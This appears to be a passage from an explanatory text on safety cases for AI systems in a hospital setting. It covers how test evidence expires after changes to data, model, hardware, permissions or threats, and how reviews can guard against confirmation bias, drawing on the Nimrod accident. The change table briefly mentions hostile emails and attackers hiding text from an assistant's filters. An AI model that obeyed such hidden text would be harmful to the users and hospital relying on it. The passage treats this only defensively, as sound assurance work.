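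The 299 tests add nothing to confidence in the first claim, because a classifier with a true rate just above 0.1% would pass them almost as often as one that meets the claim. The conservative and simple calculations give the same answer for the team's requirement, that the rate is below 1%. A hospital that sees a figure of "99%" should therefore check which claim it refers to.

The method still relies on someone's estimate of 90%, and on independent tests that resemble real use. Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed proposals for calculating confidence in assurance arguments and showed that the proposed methods can give implausible results. The calculation is more useful for finding out which assumption matters than for producing an overall confidence figure for the assurance case.

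### When evidence expires

Each of these results applies to a particular system in a particular setting. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, warns that AI systems may be sensitive to changes in operating context, data quality, cyber threats and model updates. Typical changes would affect the two invented systems as follows.

| Change | Evidence that no longer applies | Evidence that usually still applies |
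|---|---|---|
| Data: the team retrains the classifier with 5,000 new images | Data counts and all tests of the old model | Hazard list, thresholds, mock-up trials |
| Model: the vendor updates the assistant's language model | Tests of ordinary replies and hostile emails | Proof that any revision of a draft cancels its approval |
| Hardware precision: the classifier moves to a smaller computer | Sensitivity, flip rates and speed | Data counts and checks of the labels |
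| Permissions: the assistant may now read appointment details | Threat model and trials with the obedient stand-in | Tests of replies that don't use the calendar |
| Domain of use: the hospital adds children's X-rays | Nearly everything, starting with the hazard list | Tests of the standby server |
| Threats: attackers find a new way to hide text | Filter tests and estimates of attackers' effort | Tests of accidental faults |

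A change in hardware precision is easy to overlook because the model is supposedly the same. A smaller computer may store each weight in 8 bits instead of 32, which slightly changes the model's scores. Suppose the scores move by up to 0.01, and 1.5% of images have scores within 0.01 of the flagging threshold. Up to 1.5% of answers could then change, which is more than the 1% allowed for rotation. The team can count these borderline images before it buys the hardware.

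Evidence can also lose its value even when the system has not changed. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that was already in clinical use when a new hazard was discovered. The system could correctly identify cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team reopened the hazard analysis from the design stage.

Repeating the whole check after every change would take too long, and teams would start to avoid reporting small changes. A better rule is to repeat any part whose result could have been different if the change had already been in place. In practice:

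1. Write down the change, including changes made by suppliers, users or attackers.
2. Use the traceability links to find the evidence that depends on whatever changed. If nobody knows what a result depends on, treat it as expired.
3. Keep a result only if someone can explain why the change could not have affected it. Repeat the others.
4. If a repeated result differs from the old one, go back to step 3 for everything that relied on it.
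5. Compare the new version with the last one that passed the full set of tests, as well as with the previous version.

The last step guards against slow decline. If five updates each reduce the classifier's sensitivity by 0.8 points, each one stays within a 3-point limit when the team compares it with the previous version, but together they reduce sensitivity by 4 points.

Suppose the maker of scanner C releases software that increases the contrast of its images. The tests on A and B, the thresholds and the standby server's results still apply, but the 620-patient test on C does not. If the hospital has kept the scanner's raw data, the maker may be able to reprocess the same 620 patients' scans with the new software, which would save a month of collecting new ones. The team can use these patients again unless the classifier fails and has to go back to training. EASA warns that going back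 to training in this way may invalidate the test data.

### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that asking people to show that a system is safe leads them to look for evidence that it is. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. She wanted analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also complained that there was little evidence on whether safety cases work.

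Her best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the fleet the year before. In his 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown for 30 years. They had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

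*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) lists "proven in use", which appeals to a long record of use, among the usual safety arguments for conventional systems and mentions research on their pitfalls. A supplier might make this argument for the classifier by saying that 40 hospitals already use it. That would be poor evidence about scanner C if none of those hospitals owns that scanner.

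Defenders of safety cases reply that Haddon-Cave blamed careless work and did not recommend abandoning the method. He wanted shorter cases that focus on the risks, and proposed calling them "risk cases". The reply is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the format encourages carelessness.

Independent challenge is the usual remedy. The Nimrod project had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but according to the review, it failed to read BAE Systems' reports or check the work properly. Independent advisers therefore also need the time and the original data to do the work.

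Explicit defeaters address Leveson's objection more directly, since they make the search for failure part of the case. In a psychology study that gives some support for this, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) had people with strong views on the death penalty read research about it. Participants were less biased when asked whether they would have judged the same study differently if its results had pointed the other way. Asking them to be fair and unbiased made little difference. The participants were students, not engineers, but a reviewer can ask a design team the same kind of question, such as whether the team would still have pointed out that scanner C's patients differed from those on A and B if the pilot had done well on C.

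EASA recommends that teams checking whether data are representative set the requirements for a statistical method before choosing one, to avoid confirmation bias. For the same reason, when a team considers defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false, it should write down in advance which result would make it withdraw the claim.

There is still little direct evidence about safety cases. For a 2017 report to NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits and found evidence for and against them, along with caveats. The report is better evidence of what practitioners believe than of whether systems with a safety case have fewer accidents. An effect on accidents would be hard to measure because accidents are rare and the systems differ so much.

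Leveson is probably right about the risk of bias, but her alternative and a case with serious defeaters would lead a team to do much the same work. A team can also measure how well its reviewers challenge a case. Before the review, someone plants ten realistic flaws in a copy, such as a test result from the wrong model version or an assumption that contradicts the data plan. If the reviewers find only three, their approval of the rest of the case is very weak evidence that it is sound.
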